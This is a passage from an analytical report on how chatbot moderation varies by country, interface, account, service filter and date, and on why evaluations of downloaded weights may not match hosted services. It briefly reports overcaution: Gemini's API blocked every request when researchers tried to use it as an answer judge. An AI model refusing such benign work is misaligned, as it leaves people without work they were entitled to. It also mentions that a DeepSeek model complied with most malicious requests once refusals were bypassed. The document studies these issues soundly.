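The starkest difference in the study was that some companies refused to serve certain countries. OpenAI's models answered in Germany but not in China, Cuba, Iran or Russia. The researchers could connect to the companies' servers from these countries, but received a message that the service was unavailable there. The companies themselves had blocked access, so local users got no answers, even to harmless questions.

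Moderation also differed between countries where all eight models were available. The models moderated political content 38.3% more than average for requests from Germany and 34.1% more for requests from Brazil. If that average was the 17.1% rate for political content across all models, the rates were about 24% for Germany and 23% for Brazil.

In the most striking example, Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated statements about German politics just over 50% of the time when accessed from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. The rate from India was 21 percentage points, or 74%, higher than the rate from Brazil.

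This gap may partly reflect chance or differences in the questions asked. There were about 350 combinations of model, subject and the statements' country of origin, and the researchers highlighted those that varied most. Among so many, some large gaps would appear by chance. For each country's statements on a subject, the researchers also chose ten to use everywhere and drew up to ten more at random, which they label "variable". If India and Brazil got different random statements, this could explain part of the gap. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because results on the two random halves would then have to differ by 42 points.

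The researchers asked each question only once per model, language and location, and they acknowledge that repeating the questions would have been better. Without repeats, it is hard to separate the effect of location from the ordinary variation in a model's replies to the same question. Suppose someone sends 200 prompts twice from Berlin and once from São Paulo. Fifteen replies change from an answer to a refusal or back between the two Berlin runs, and 17 do between the first Berlin run and the São Paulo run. Location seems to matter very little here, but a researcher who had skipped the second Berlin run might have attributed all 17 changes to it.

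Random variation matters less for averages over many replies, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel. DeepSeek's API alone produced 75,364 replies, about 6,300 per location. The overall averages are therefore better evidence than the examples about one model and one subject, as long as each average includes the same models.

### Where the connections really were

A VPN can give a user an IP address registered in one country while the server is in another. The researchers used Proton VPN for Russia and India, and ExpressVPN for Cuba and Iran. Proton VPN's *What is Smart Routing?* places its servers for Russia in Sweden and Estonia, and its only servers for India in Singapore. ExpressVPN's *virtual server locations* places its Cuban server in the United States. These lists date from 2026, after the tests, so the servers may have been elsewhere at the time.

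The server's physical location may not matter, because an AI company normally sees only the IP address and looks up its country in a database. The researchers checked their addresses in IPinfo's database, which listed them in the intended countries. But another database may list a different country for the same address. IPinfo also reports 97 countries where at least one VPN brand appeared only as a virtual location or couldn't be measured.

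The connection from China matters most for premise 4, but there are conflicting signs about whether the companies recognised it as Chinese. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all refused to serve it, as one would expect if they did. Google's two Gemini models answered, even though Google doesn't list mainland China or Hong Kong among the places where the Gemini API is available. A developer, Baptiste_Richetin, reported in *API Access Issue from Server in Hong Kong* that the API had rejected requests from a server there because of its location. Google therefore probably didn't recognise the study's connection as Chinese.

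AdGuard VPN's *Ultra-fast VPN servers in China* describes the server behind such a connection as being in China. It is unclear whether DeepSeek treated the researchers' requests as Chinese. If it did, a stricter political filter for Chinese addresses should have led to more moderation of politics from China. Lipphardt and colleagues report unusually high moderation from China for hate speech, 54.5% above average, but don't list politics. This is weak evidence that DeepSeek's API had no extra political filter for mainland addresses.

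The evidence is weaker still for the chatbot that people in China use, because the researchers tested only APIs. A VPN also changes the IP address but not the account. A company that applied its restrictions to accounts registered in China would have treated all the researchers' requests the same, wherever they seemed to come from.

### Chinese chatbots in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan

Ablove and colleagues avoided the uncertainty about VPNs by using public Wi-Fi in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025. They checked whether companies ran separate versions of their websites, or ran the same site everywhere but blocked different questions depending on the user's location.

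They found neither. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked prompts on input consistently across the three places. Baidu-Chat, which mostly blocks later, stopped 14 questions before the search stage in all three. Kimi and Baidu-Chat each connected users in every location to the same server address.

The check does not show whether users in mainland China encounter more blocking. The researchers do not report running it from there, and their comparison of locations covered the blocking of input and search but not of output, which was more erratic.

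Their sample also leaned towards services open to foreigners. Many Chinese chatbots require a phone number to register, and some accept only mainland Chinese numbers, which are linked to identity documents. A service that admits only such users has no foreign customers to exempt from restrictions, so it can't differ between countries. But it may be stricter than the services that researchers abroad can easily test.

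All five services had filters, wherever their servers were. Kimi's chat connection led to mainland China, Baidu-Chat's to Hong Kong, and those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao to addresses in North America. (Some of the North American addresses belonged to companies that relay traffic, so the models themselves may have been running elsewhere.)

At least one company had the information needed to treat users differently by country. Doubao's website sent the user's country and IP address to a server in China while a chat was open. Websites collect such data for many reasons, and the study found no sign that Doubao used it to decide what to block.

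### DeepSeek's API and a local copy

Lipphardt and colleagues also compared DeepSeek's API with a copy of DeepSeek-V3 on their own servers. They write in their abstract and conclusion that the local copy moderated more, but in their results section they report soft moderation in 26.8% of replies through the API and 23.2% from the local copy. The API also has a higher rate, 26.3%, in their instructions for checking the results, so the abstract is probably wrong.

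The overall gap of about 3.6 points is small, but it was much larger on one subject, religion in China. DeepSeek's moderation rate for statements on that subject was 41.4% through the API and about 24% locally, compared with 1.7% for GPT-4o-mini. A researcher who tested only the local copy would have found a clear difference between DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini but greatly underestimated how often the API moderated such statements.

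DeepSeek's service may have made the model's answers more cautious, but probably not through a filter that simply blocks answers. Such a filter would have raised the refusal rate, which was slightly lower through the API (3.5%) than when the model ran locally (4%). Hidden instructions could have made the answers more cautious. Different settings could have too, because the researchers left both versions on their defaults, which may not have matched.

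False statements were about equally common in the local copy and the API. Two other models flagged factual errors in 6.87% of the local copy's replies and 6.38% of the API's, compared with 1.92% of GPT-4.1's. Most of these errors seem to have come from the model itself rather than from anything DeepSeek added to its service.

The researchers suggest that companies filter sensitive questions early in the process, because moderated replies arrived after a median of 3.3 seconds and other replies after 6.0. But the moderated replies were also less than half as long, and shorter text takes less time to write, so the difference in speed is poor evidence of a separate filter.

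### ChatGPT and Gemini on the web

American chatbots may also give different answers on their websites and through their APIs. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dual Standards* by putting 100 sensitive statements in English to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both interfaces. They sent everything from California within one week of October 2025, so differences in location, language and date can't explain the results. They typed the website prompts by hand because the sites blocked their software.

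Two of the researchers then judged together which answer in each pair was more moderated. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the pairs separately. The table shows how many of the 100 pairs each judge considered more moderated on one interface. The judges rated the rest as equal.

| Judge | Gemini: website more | Gemini: API more | ChatGPT: website more | ChatGPT: API more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
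| Two researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

All the judges found the websites more restrictive, which the paper treats as its main result, but only Claude's judgements show a gap too large to be plausibly due to chance. The human judgements provide almost no support for the result. If the interface made no difference, a split at least as uneven as their six to four would occur about three quarters of the time, and one at least as uneven as GPT-4o's 18 to nine for Gemini about 12% of the time.

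The judges also agreed poorly about individual answers. The study measures this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by luck. If *p* is the share of cases on which they agree and *e* is the share expected by chance, then

*κ = (p − e) / (1 − e).*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For ChatGPT, the researchers and Claude agreed on 14% of pairs. Given how often each used the four possible ratings, they would be expected to agree on about 10.5% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.14 − 0.105) / (1 − 0.105), or about 0.04. Across both chatbots and all pairs of judges, kappa for moderation ranged from 0.04 to 0.28.

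The judges may have disagreed because the concept is vague. In many of the most disputed cases, an answer contained both useful information and a warning. One judge might see the warning as a restriction and another as helpful context. The researchers also tried to use Gemini as a judge, but its API blocked every request for safety reasons.

A fourth method complicates these findings. The team used a classifier from its earlier study to rate each answer separately, without comparing the two interfaces. It labelled 86% of ChatGPT's website answers as moderated, compared with 26% of its API answers. For Gemini, the share was higher through the API, at 89%, than on the website, at 78%.

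Answer length might explain this reversal. ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long on the website as through the API, while Gemini's were about a third longer through the API. In both cases the classifier found more moderation in the longer answers, perhaps because they had more room for warnings. The team did not include harmless questions as a control, so the results don't show whether the classifier would also flag long answers to those.

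The study gives good evidence that the two interfaces produce answers of different lengths and so are not interchangeable. It gives much weaker evidence that one is more restricted. The evidence for an interface effect is stronger for some Chinese services, where researchers have seen error codes from filters or got an answer from the same model by another route.

### Restrictions tied to an account or a product

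Companies can also apply restrictions based on how a user registered or which version of a product they installed. The user then faces the same rules when they travel, and a tester who changes only their IP address will miss the difference.

WeChat, Tencent's messaging app, is the clearest example. *One App, Two Systems*, a 2016 study by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, compared accounts registered with Chinese and foreign phone numbers. WeChat filtered keywords only for accounts registered with a mainland number, and the filtering continued if the user later switched to a foreign number. A student who moved from Shanghai to Toronto and got a Canadian number could therefore still have messages censored. The same research found that WeChat could block a combination of words, as Ablove and colleagues note.

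Skype's main version in China was once a separate program, TOM-Skype, which had keyword filters and surveillance. Ablove and colleagues cite 2011 research which found that most of the filtering took place on the user's computer. Because this filtering was part of the installed program, it would presumably have worked the same way on a computer outside China.

Restrictions meant for one country can also reach users in others. In 2022 the Citizen Lab found that Microsoft's search engine Bing, which operates in China, withheld automatic search suggestions for politically sensitive Chinese names from users in the United States and Canada too. Microsoft attributed this to a technical error. The restriction made commercial sense only in China, but a test from Toronto would have detected it.

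If a chatbot's filter depended on the user's account, as WeChat's did, researchers abroad with foreign accounts would underestimate how much mainland users are restricted. But if a filter meant for China also affected users abroad, as Bing's did, those researchers would see at least part of the restriction and might wrongly attribute it to the model's weights.

Some Chinese companies also offer separate chatbots at home and abroad. ByteDance runs Doubao in China and launched a different app, Cici, for other countries. Asking both the same questions on the same day would show how much their answers differ, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of the country, because the two apps might run on different models. To do that, a researcher would need to test a mainland account and a foreign account on the same service, using each account from both countries.

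Suppose a chatbot refuses 60 of 100 questions from a mainland account and 20 of 100 from a German account, whether the user is in Shanghai or Berlin. The 40-point difference is then due entirely to the account. A researcher who tested only a mainland account in Shanghai and a German account in Berlin would find the same difference but couldn't tell whether the account or the location caused it. Neither the VPN study nor the check in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan compared accounts from different countries in each location.

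### Restrictions outside China

Governments outside China can also give companies reasons to restrict chatbots. In April 2024 the European Commission issued guidelines on how very large platforms and search engines should reduce risks to elections, including risks from AI-generated content. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) describes signs that Microsoft added a layer to its chatbot Copilot in May to block questions about elections. By July both Copilot and Gemini displayed standard refusals to such questions.

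The timing suggests that the guidelines may have contributed, but doesn't prove it. The United States was also about to hold an election, and the companies had reputations to protect. Stanusch and colleagues tested questions about both the European and American elections. If European rules had been the only reason for the refusals, companies might have limited them to European elections or users.

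They asked their questions in ten languages, mostly from the Netherlands, and used a Dutch internet address where they could. They report major inconsistencies between languages in how the chatbots moderated answers. Someone comparing a German prompt from Berlin with an English prompt from London might easily mistake such an inconsistency for a difference between countries.

Turkey took more direct action in July 2025, when a court in Ankara ordered some of Grok's content blocked. The chatbot, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced insults against President Erdoğan. Grok posts its answers publicly on the social network X, so a government can have individual answers hidden from readers in its country, much as it can with people's posts. Hiding them doesn't change the model, which might give a similar answer to the next person who asks.

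## When a test in one country describes the model used in another

In the tests so far, the user's location has mattered less than the model or the language. But evaluators and users in different countries often differ in more than location. A government laboratory in the United States may run a model's weights on its own servers and ask questions in English, while someone in Chengdu uses the developer's app in Chinese. The laboratory's results may not apply to that app.

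### Transfer between settings

Transfer is how well a result measured in one setting holds in another. For a rate, the simplest measure of transfer is the difference between the rates in the two settings. If a model refuses 10% of sensitive prompts in the laboratory and 12% in the app, the laboratory result understates the rate for the app's users by two percentage points.

A service filter can make the error much larger, as an example with invented numbers shows. A model's weights refuse 10% of sensitive prompts, and a filter on the developer's service independently blocks 35% of the rest. Of 1,000 sensitive prompts, the model refuses 100. The filter blocks 35% of the other 900, which is 315. Users get no answer to 415 prompts, or 41.5%, while a test of the weights alone reports 10%, an error of 31.5 points. If the model refuses a share *m* and the filter blocks a share *f* of the rest,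 the rate of non-answers is

*n = m + (1 − m)f.*

The assumption that the filter and the model act independently matters if a researcher knows only that the filter blocks 35% of all sensitive prompts, because both may react to the same prompts. If the filter blocks everything the model would have refused, users get no answer to 35% of sensitive prompts. If the filter blocks none of the prompts the model would have refused, that rises to 45%. Companies probably aim both at the same subjects, so the true rate would often be closer to 35% than to 45%.

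The error can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a second model refuses 25% of sensitive prompts and its service has no filter. It would appear more restricted than the first model in a test of the weights, but less restricted to users of the two services.

The 10% figure still applies to a company that downloads the weights and runs them itself. A test of the developer's app would mislead that company.

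### From sensitive prompts to all prompts

People ask chatbots about many subjects, and most have nothing to do with Chinese politics. The overall rate of non-answers is the sum, over all subjects, of each subject's share of prompts (*s*) multiplied by its rate of non-answers (*r*):

*R = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + s₃r₃ + …*

The table applies this to the invented service above, assuming that it answers every prompt on other subjects.

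| Share of prompts that are sensitive | Overall rate predicted from the weights | Overall rate that users meet | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.415% | about 0.3 points |
| 10% | 1.0% | 4.15% | 3.15 points |

The same 31.5-point error on sensitive prompts is barely noticeable in the first population and fairly important in the second.

Misjudging the topic mix can cause as large an error as overlooking the filter. Suppose an evaluator correctly measures the 41.5% rate but assumes that 1% of prompts are sensitive in a country where 10% are. The evaluator predicts an overall rate of 0.415% when the true rate is 4.15%. This error of about 3.7 points is larger than the error from testing the weights alone with the correct topic mix.

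The topic gap between Weibo and Twitter suggests that the shares *s* can differ greatly between two populations who write the same language. It doesn't measure *r*, the rate at which a model fails to answer a fixed question. It also doesn't give the shares for chatbots, because people use them for homework, code and private worries that they are unlikely to post on a microblog.

The restriction may also change what users ask about. If users learn that a chatbot won't discuss politics, they may stop asking, and sensitive prompts might fall from 10% of the total to 2%. The overall rate of non-answers would then fall from 4.15% to 0.83%, even though the restriction hadn't loosened. A company that reported only its overall rate would appear to have improved.

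### How the US government tested Chinese models

The most prominent official tests of Chinese models come from CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST. By October 2026, it had changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Its mandate includes assessing the abilities of "adversary" systems and any "malign foreign influence" that arises from using them, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

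The table covers its main published tests of Chinese models up to July 2026.

| Published | Model | Where the model ran | Test of political answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Locally, from the weights | Yes, in English and Chinese |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Not stated | Yes, in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cloud servers under CAISI's control | No |
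| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cloud servers under CAISI's control | No |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with the UK's institute) | Not stated | No |

In the first of these tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that on one set of questions, V3.1 agreed with misleading Party claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. That is about twice the American rate in English and at least four times the American rate in Chinese.

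CAISI ran the weights locally, so these rates exclude anything DeepSeek's own filter would have blocked. They are evidence about the model, and they probably understate how often users of DeepSeek's chatbot fail to get a straight answer. The announcement also had a political purpose. In it, the US commerce secretary called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements could still be right, but the political purpose is a reason for somebody else to repeat the test.

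CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most explicit of the reports about its test setting. The evaluators downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on their own cloud servers. They sent nothing to the developers' APIs or to other companies that host the Chinese models. They warn that tests of those services might produce different results, especially for security and safeguards.

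CAISI also tried to match the version of GLM-5.2 that Z.ai's customers use. Developers can store a model's weights with less numerical precision to save memory and computing time, though this may slightly change its answers. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with 8 bits per number instead of 16 because Z.ai seemed to do so.

How well these results apply depends on the user. A company in Ohio that runs an unmodified copy of GLM-5.2 is in nearly the same position as the evaluators. A programmer in Ohio who pays for Z.ai's API is in a different position, despite being in the same country. For someone who uses a chatbot app in China, the host, the interface and probably the language differ, and the report contains no test of political answers.

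A company that trains the weights further is also no longer using the model that was tested. The restrictions may not carry over to the new model, as with the CTGT model that Albergotti described.

### Joint tests and European rules

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how a British and an American institute jointly measured one model's ability to attack computer systems. The institutes didn't compare answers between the two countries.

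Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes reported their results on 23 July, so they probably tested the model before anyone could download it. They write that they ran only a selection of tests because of the model's "hosting setup", but they don't say who hosted it. In a test of political questions, that would be a serious omission. Quelle and colleagues' requests to Kimi K3 often triggered a filter, so results from Moonshot's service could differ widely from those of a copy run without the filter.

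Even without such a filter, two official tests of the same model may give slightly different results. The joint report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that involve attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine. CAISI had given it 21.4%, plus or minus 0.9 points, in its own report that month. It is unclear what changed. A researcher who found a gap this size between tests in two countries might easily attribute it to the countries.

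Other evaluators have also concentrated on cyberattacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities in September. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own in October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This focus is understandable, since a model that helps attackers is a more urgent problem for most governments than one that avoids talking about Tiananmen.

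European law could require tests of the version people use, but it doesn't fit chatbots well. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess risks to elections and public debate. These duties apply to services offered in Europe, so an assessment should presumably include a service's filters. But Stanusch and colleagues point out that the act defines content moderation in terms of what users post, not what a model writes. They add that the EU's AI Act covers AI models but doesn't address content moderation or freedom of expression. A Chinese chatbot with few European users could fall outside the Digital Services Act's duties and face no rules on political refusals under the AI Act.

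### Change over time

A test result can also become outdated within the same country, because the company can change the service at any time. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, tested for this by sending the same requests at regular intervals during the summer of 2025. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia texts on 421 social issues, translated them into Chinese, and asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's API to repeat them. They chose Wikipedia because its neutral tone was unlikely to trigger a refusal, so any refusal would probably be due to the subject.

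In August, GPT-4.1 began to refuse many more texts related to Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began to refuse texts about abortion medication, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who send such medication by mail. OpenAI had announced neither change. The timing doesn't show that the bill caused GPT-5's change, and Dai and colleagues treat both changes as starting points for further investigation. But even for an American model, with no Chinese rule involved, an evaluation from July would have been out of date on these subjects by September.

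The study's low overall refusal rates, from 1.2% to 3.9%, depend on the mix of topics the researchers chose. They took 401 of the issues from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and only 20 from research on censorship in China. If each issue had the same number of texts, a model that refused half the texts on those 20 and nothing else would have an overall rate of about 2.4%. DeepSeek did refuse texts on the Chinese subjects at high rates. Asking a model to repeat a text may also be a mild test, since DeepSeek-R1 showed no censorship in similar tasks such as translation.

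An official body has good reason to test downloaded weights. They don't change, so other researchers can check the result years later, which isn't possible with last year's DeepSeek app. But the result can become irrelevant when people move to a newer model. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to NIST, so the report described the company's latest model for about five weeks.

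Revising test questions can make change harder to measure. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of political questions than it had used for DeepSeek three months earlier, and it warns that the scores aren't directly comparable. The larger set is probably a better test, but to detect change, an evaluator has to keep some questions the same and report the results for those separately.

### Whether ability and safety results are affected

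Most evaluations concern mathematics, programming or dangerous knowledge, and political restrictions leave ordinary measures of ability largely intact. CAISI (2026) ran its own copy of DeepSeek's V4 Pro and reproduced the developer's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It did the same for GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond and on a mathematics competition. The scores matched even though the developers and the official tester ran the models in different countries.

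Filters would also have little effect on most ability scores, judging by how rarely most services rejected questions about companies' annual reports. Details unrelated to politics can matter much more. For mathematics questions, Z.ai recommends an instruction that asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without it. The choice of benchmark can matter even more. On the tests DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier, while on CAISI's tests it was about level with one released eight months earlier.

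The objection has exceptions even for tests of ability. The code-security studies offer inconclusive evidence that some Chinese models write less secure programs for certain customers. Services can also reject a very long prompt because one paragraph is about a restricted subject, and an automated test might record the rejection as a failure to solve the task.

The objection is much weaker for safety results. Safety tests often measure whether a model refuses a harmful request, which a service filter is meant to affect. In its 2025 test, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the evaluators used a common method of getting around refusals, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI tested a downloaded copy, so DeepSeek's own service might have blocked some of these requests or answers.

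Evaluators can choose different settings for different purposes, as CAISI did for its report on GLM-5.2. It tested American models without the developers' filters to measure their full abilities, and with the filters on, as they are for the public, to measure how well they resist misuse. It tested the Chinese models without any added filter in both cases, because someone who downloads the weights wouldn't have one.

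This comparison is sensible for judging what a criminal could get from each model, since a criminal can choose to download GLM-5.2. But it compares the refusals trained into the weights poorly, because the American results include filters and the Chinese ones don't, and it doesn't establish how safe Z.ai's hosted service is. Political filters are one reason, among others, that a safety result may fail to transfer. The same software could plausibly filter both political and dangerous requests, in which case an evaluator who bypasses the political filter also bypasses the safety filter.

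### A paired test

Researchers can find out which part of a setting changes the answers by sending identical prompts in two settings that differ in only one element. Lipphardt and colleagues varied only the interface. They ran their tests in the same place and week, put the same introductory instruction before every prompt, started a new conversation each time, cleared the browser's stored data and randomised the order of the prompts. A test of a Chinese service could use the same method to test the other elements.

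| Element | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Service filter and hidden instructions | Downloaded weights, in English | Developer's API, in English |
| Interface | Developer's API, in English | App, in English |
| Language | Developer's API, in English | Developer's API, in Chinese |
| Location | App in London, British account | App in Shanghai, British account |
| Account | App in London, British account | App in London, mainland account |
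| Date | Developer's API this week | Developer's API in three months |

Some settings appear in several rows of the table, so the design needs only seven. It should also include an eighth, in which someone in Shanghai uses the app in Chinese with a mainland account. Without it, the tests would miss a filter that reacts only to Chinese prompts from mainland accounts. This setting also matters most for premise 5, because it is how people in China ordinarily use the service.

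The prompts could include 200 on sensitive subjects and 200 that make the same requests about other countries, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment. If a service blocks both versions equally often, Chinese politics isn't the reason for the blocking. Researchers should also send each prompt several times per setting, because output filters are erratic and models' answers vary.

Pairing makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose *N* prompts each get one answer in both settings. If *b* prompts get an answer only in the first setting and *c* only in the second, the difference between the two rates is (*b* − *c*)/*N*. Its margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is about

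*1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N.*

In the invented example, the service is tested with 200 sensitive prompts. If 65 get an answer only from the weights and two only from the service, the answer rates differ by 63/200, or 31.5 percentage points, with a margin of about 7 points. If ten prompts get an answer only in London and seven only in Shanghai, the difference is 1.5 points with a margin of about 4, so location probably makes a difference of less than 6 points and may make none. With a different set of 200 prompts in each city and about 40% of them unanswered, that margin would have been nearly 10 points.

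### The costs

With 400 prompts, five repeats and eight settings, the test produces 16,000 answers. Testing every possible combination of the same elements would take 34 settings and 68,000 answers (the weights have no account or location, and they don't change with the date). But if the eighth setting were far more restricted than the rest, the researchers would have to test some of the missing combinations to find out why.

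The API requests are easy to automate, but half of the 16,000 prompts go through the app. If the app blocks automated prompts, researchers may have to enter these 8,000 by hand, which would take 133 hours at one a minute.

Someone then has to judge the answers. Counting error messages and short refusals is easy, but it misses steering. In the interface study, GPT-4o and Claude agreed with each other much more on whether two answers contained similar information (an average kappa of 0.64) than on which was more moderated (0.23). Judges could therefore first check whether the answers contain similar information, then closely examine only the pairs that differ. This would still require people who know the subject, because both models agreed poorly with the human raters even on similarity.

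A developer may also run a newer model on its service than the one it has published, in which case the first row of the table would compare two different models. Researchers can check whether both get the same score on an ability test, much as CAISI checked its copies against published scores. But matching scores can't rule out a political difference, since ability tests didn't reveal the censorship that Naseh and colleagues trained into a small model.

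The mainland account may be the hardest to get, because many services link accounts to identity documents. A volunteer who sent hundreds of questions about Tiananmen and Xi Jinping under their own name could get into trouble, since providers have to report illegal content. Researchers could reduce the risk by using fewer and milder questions for that account, such as who leads China, which some chatbots refused to answer in 2025. The result would be less precise and would cover only the questions that were safe to ask.
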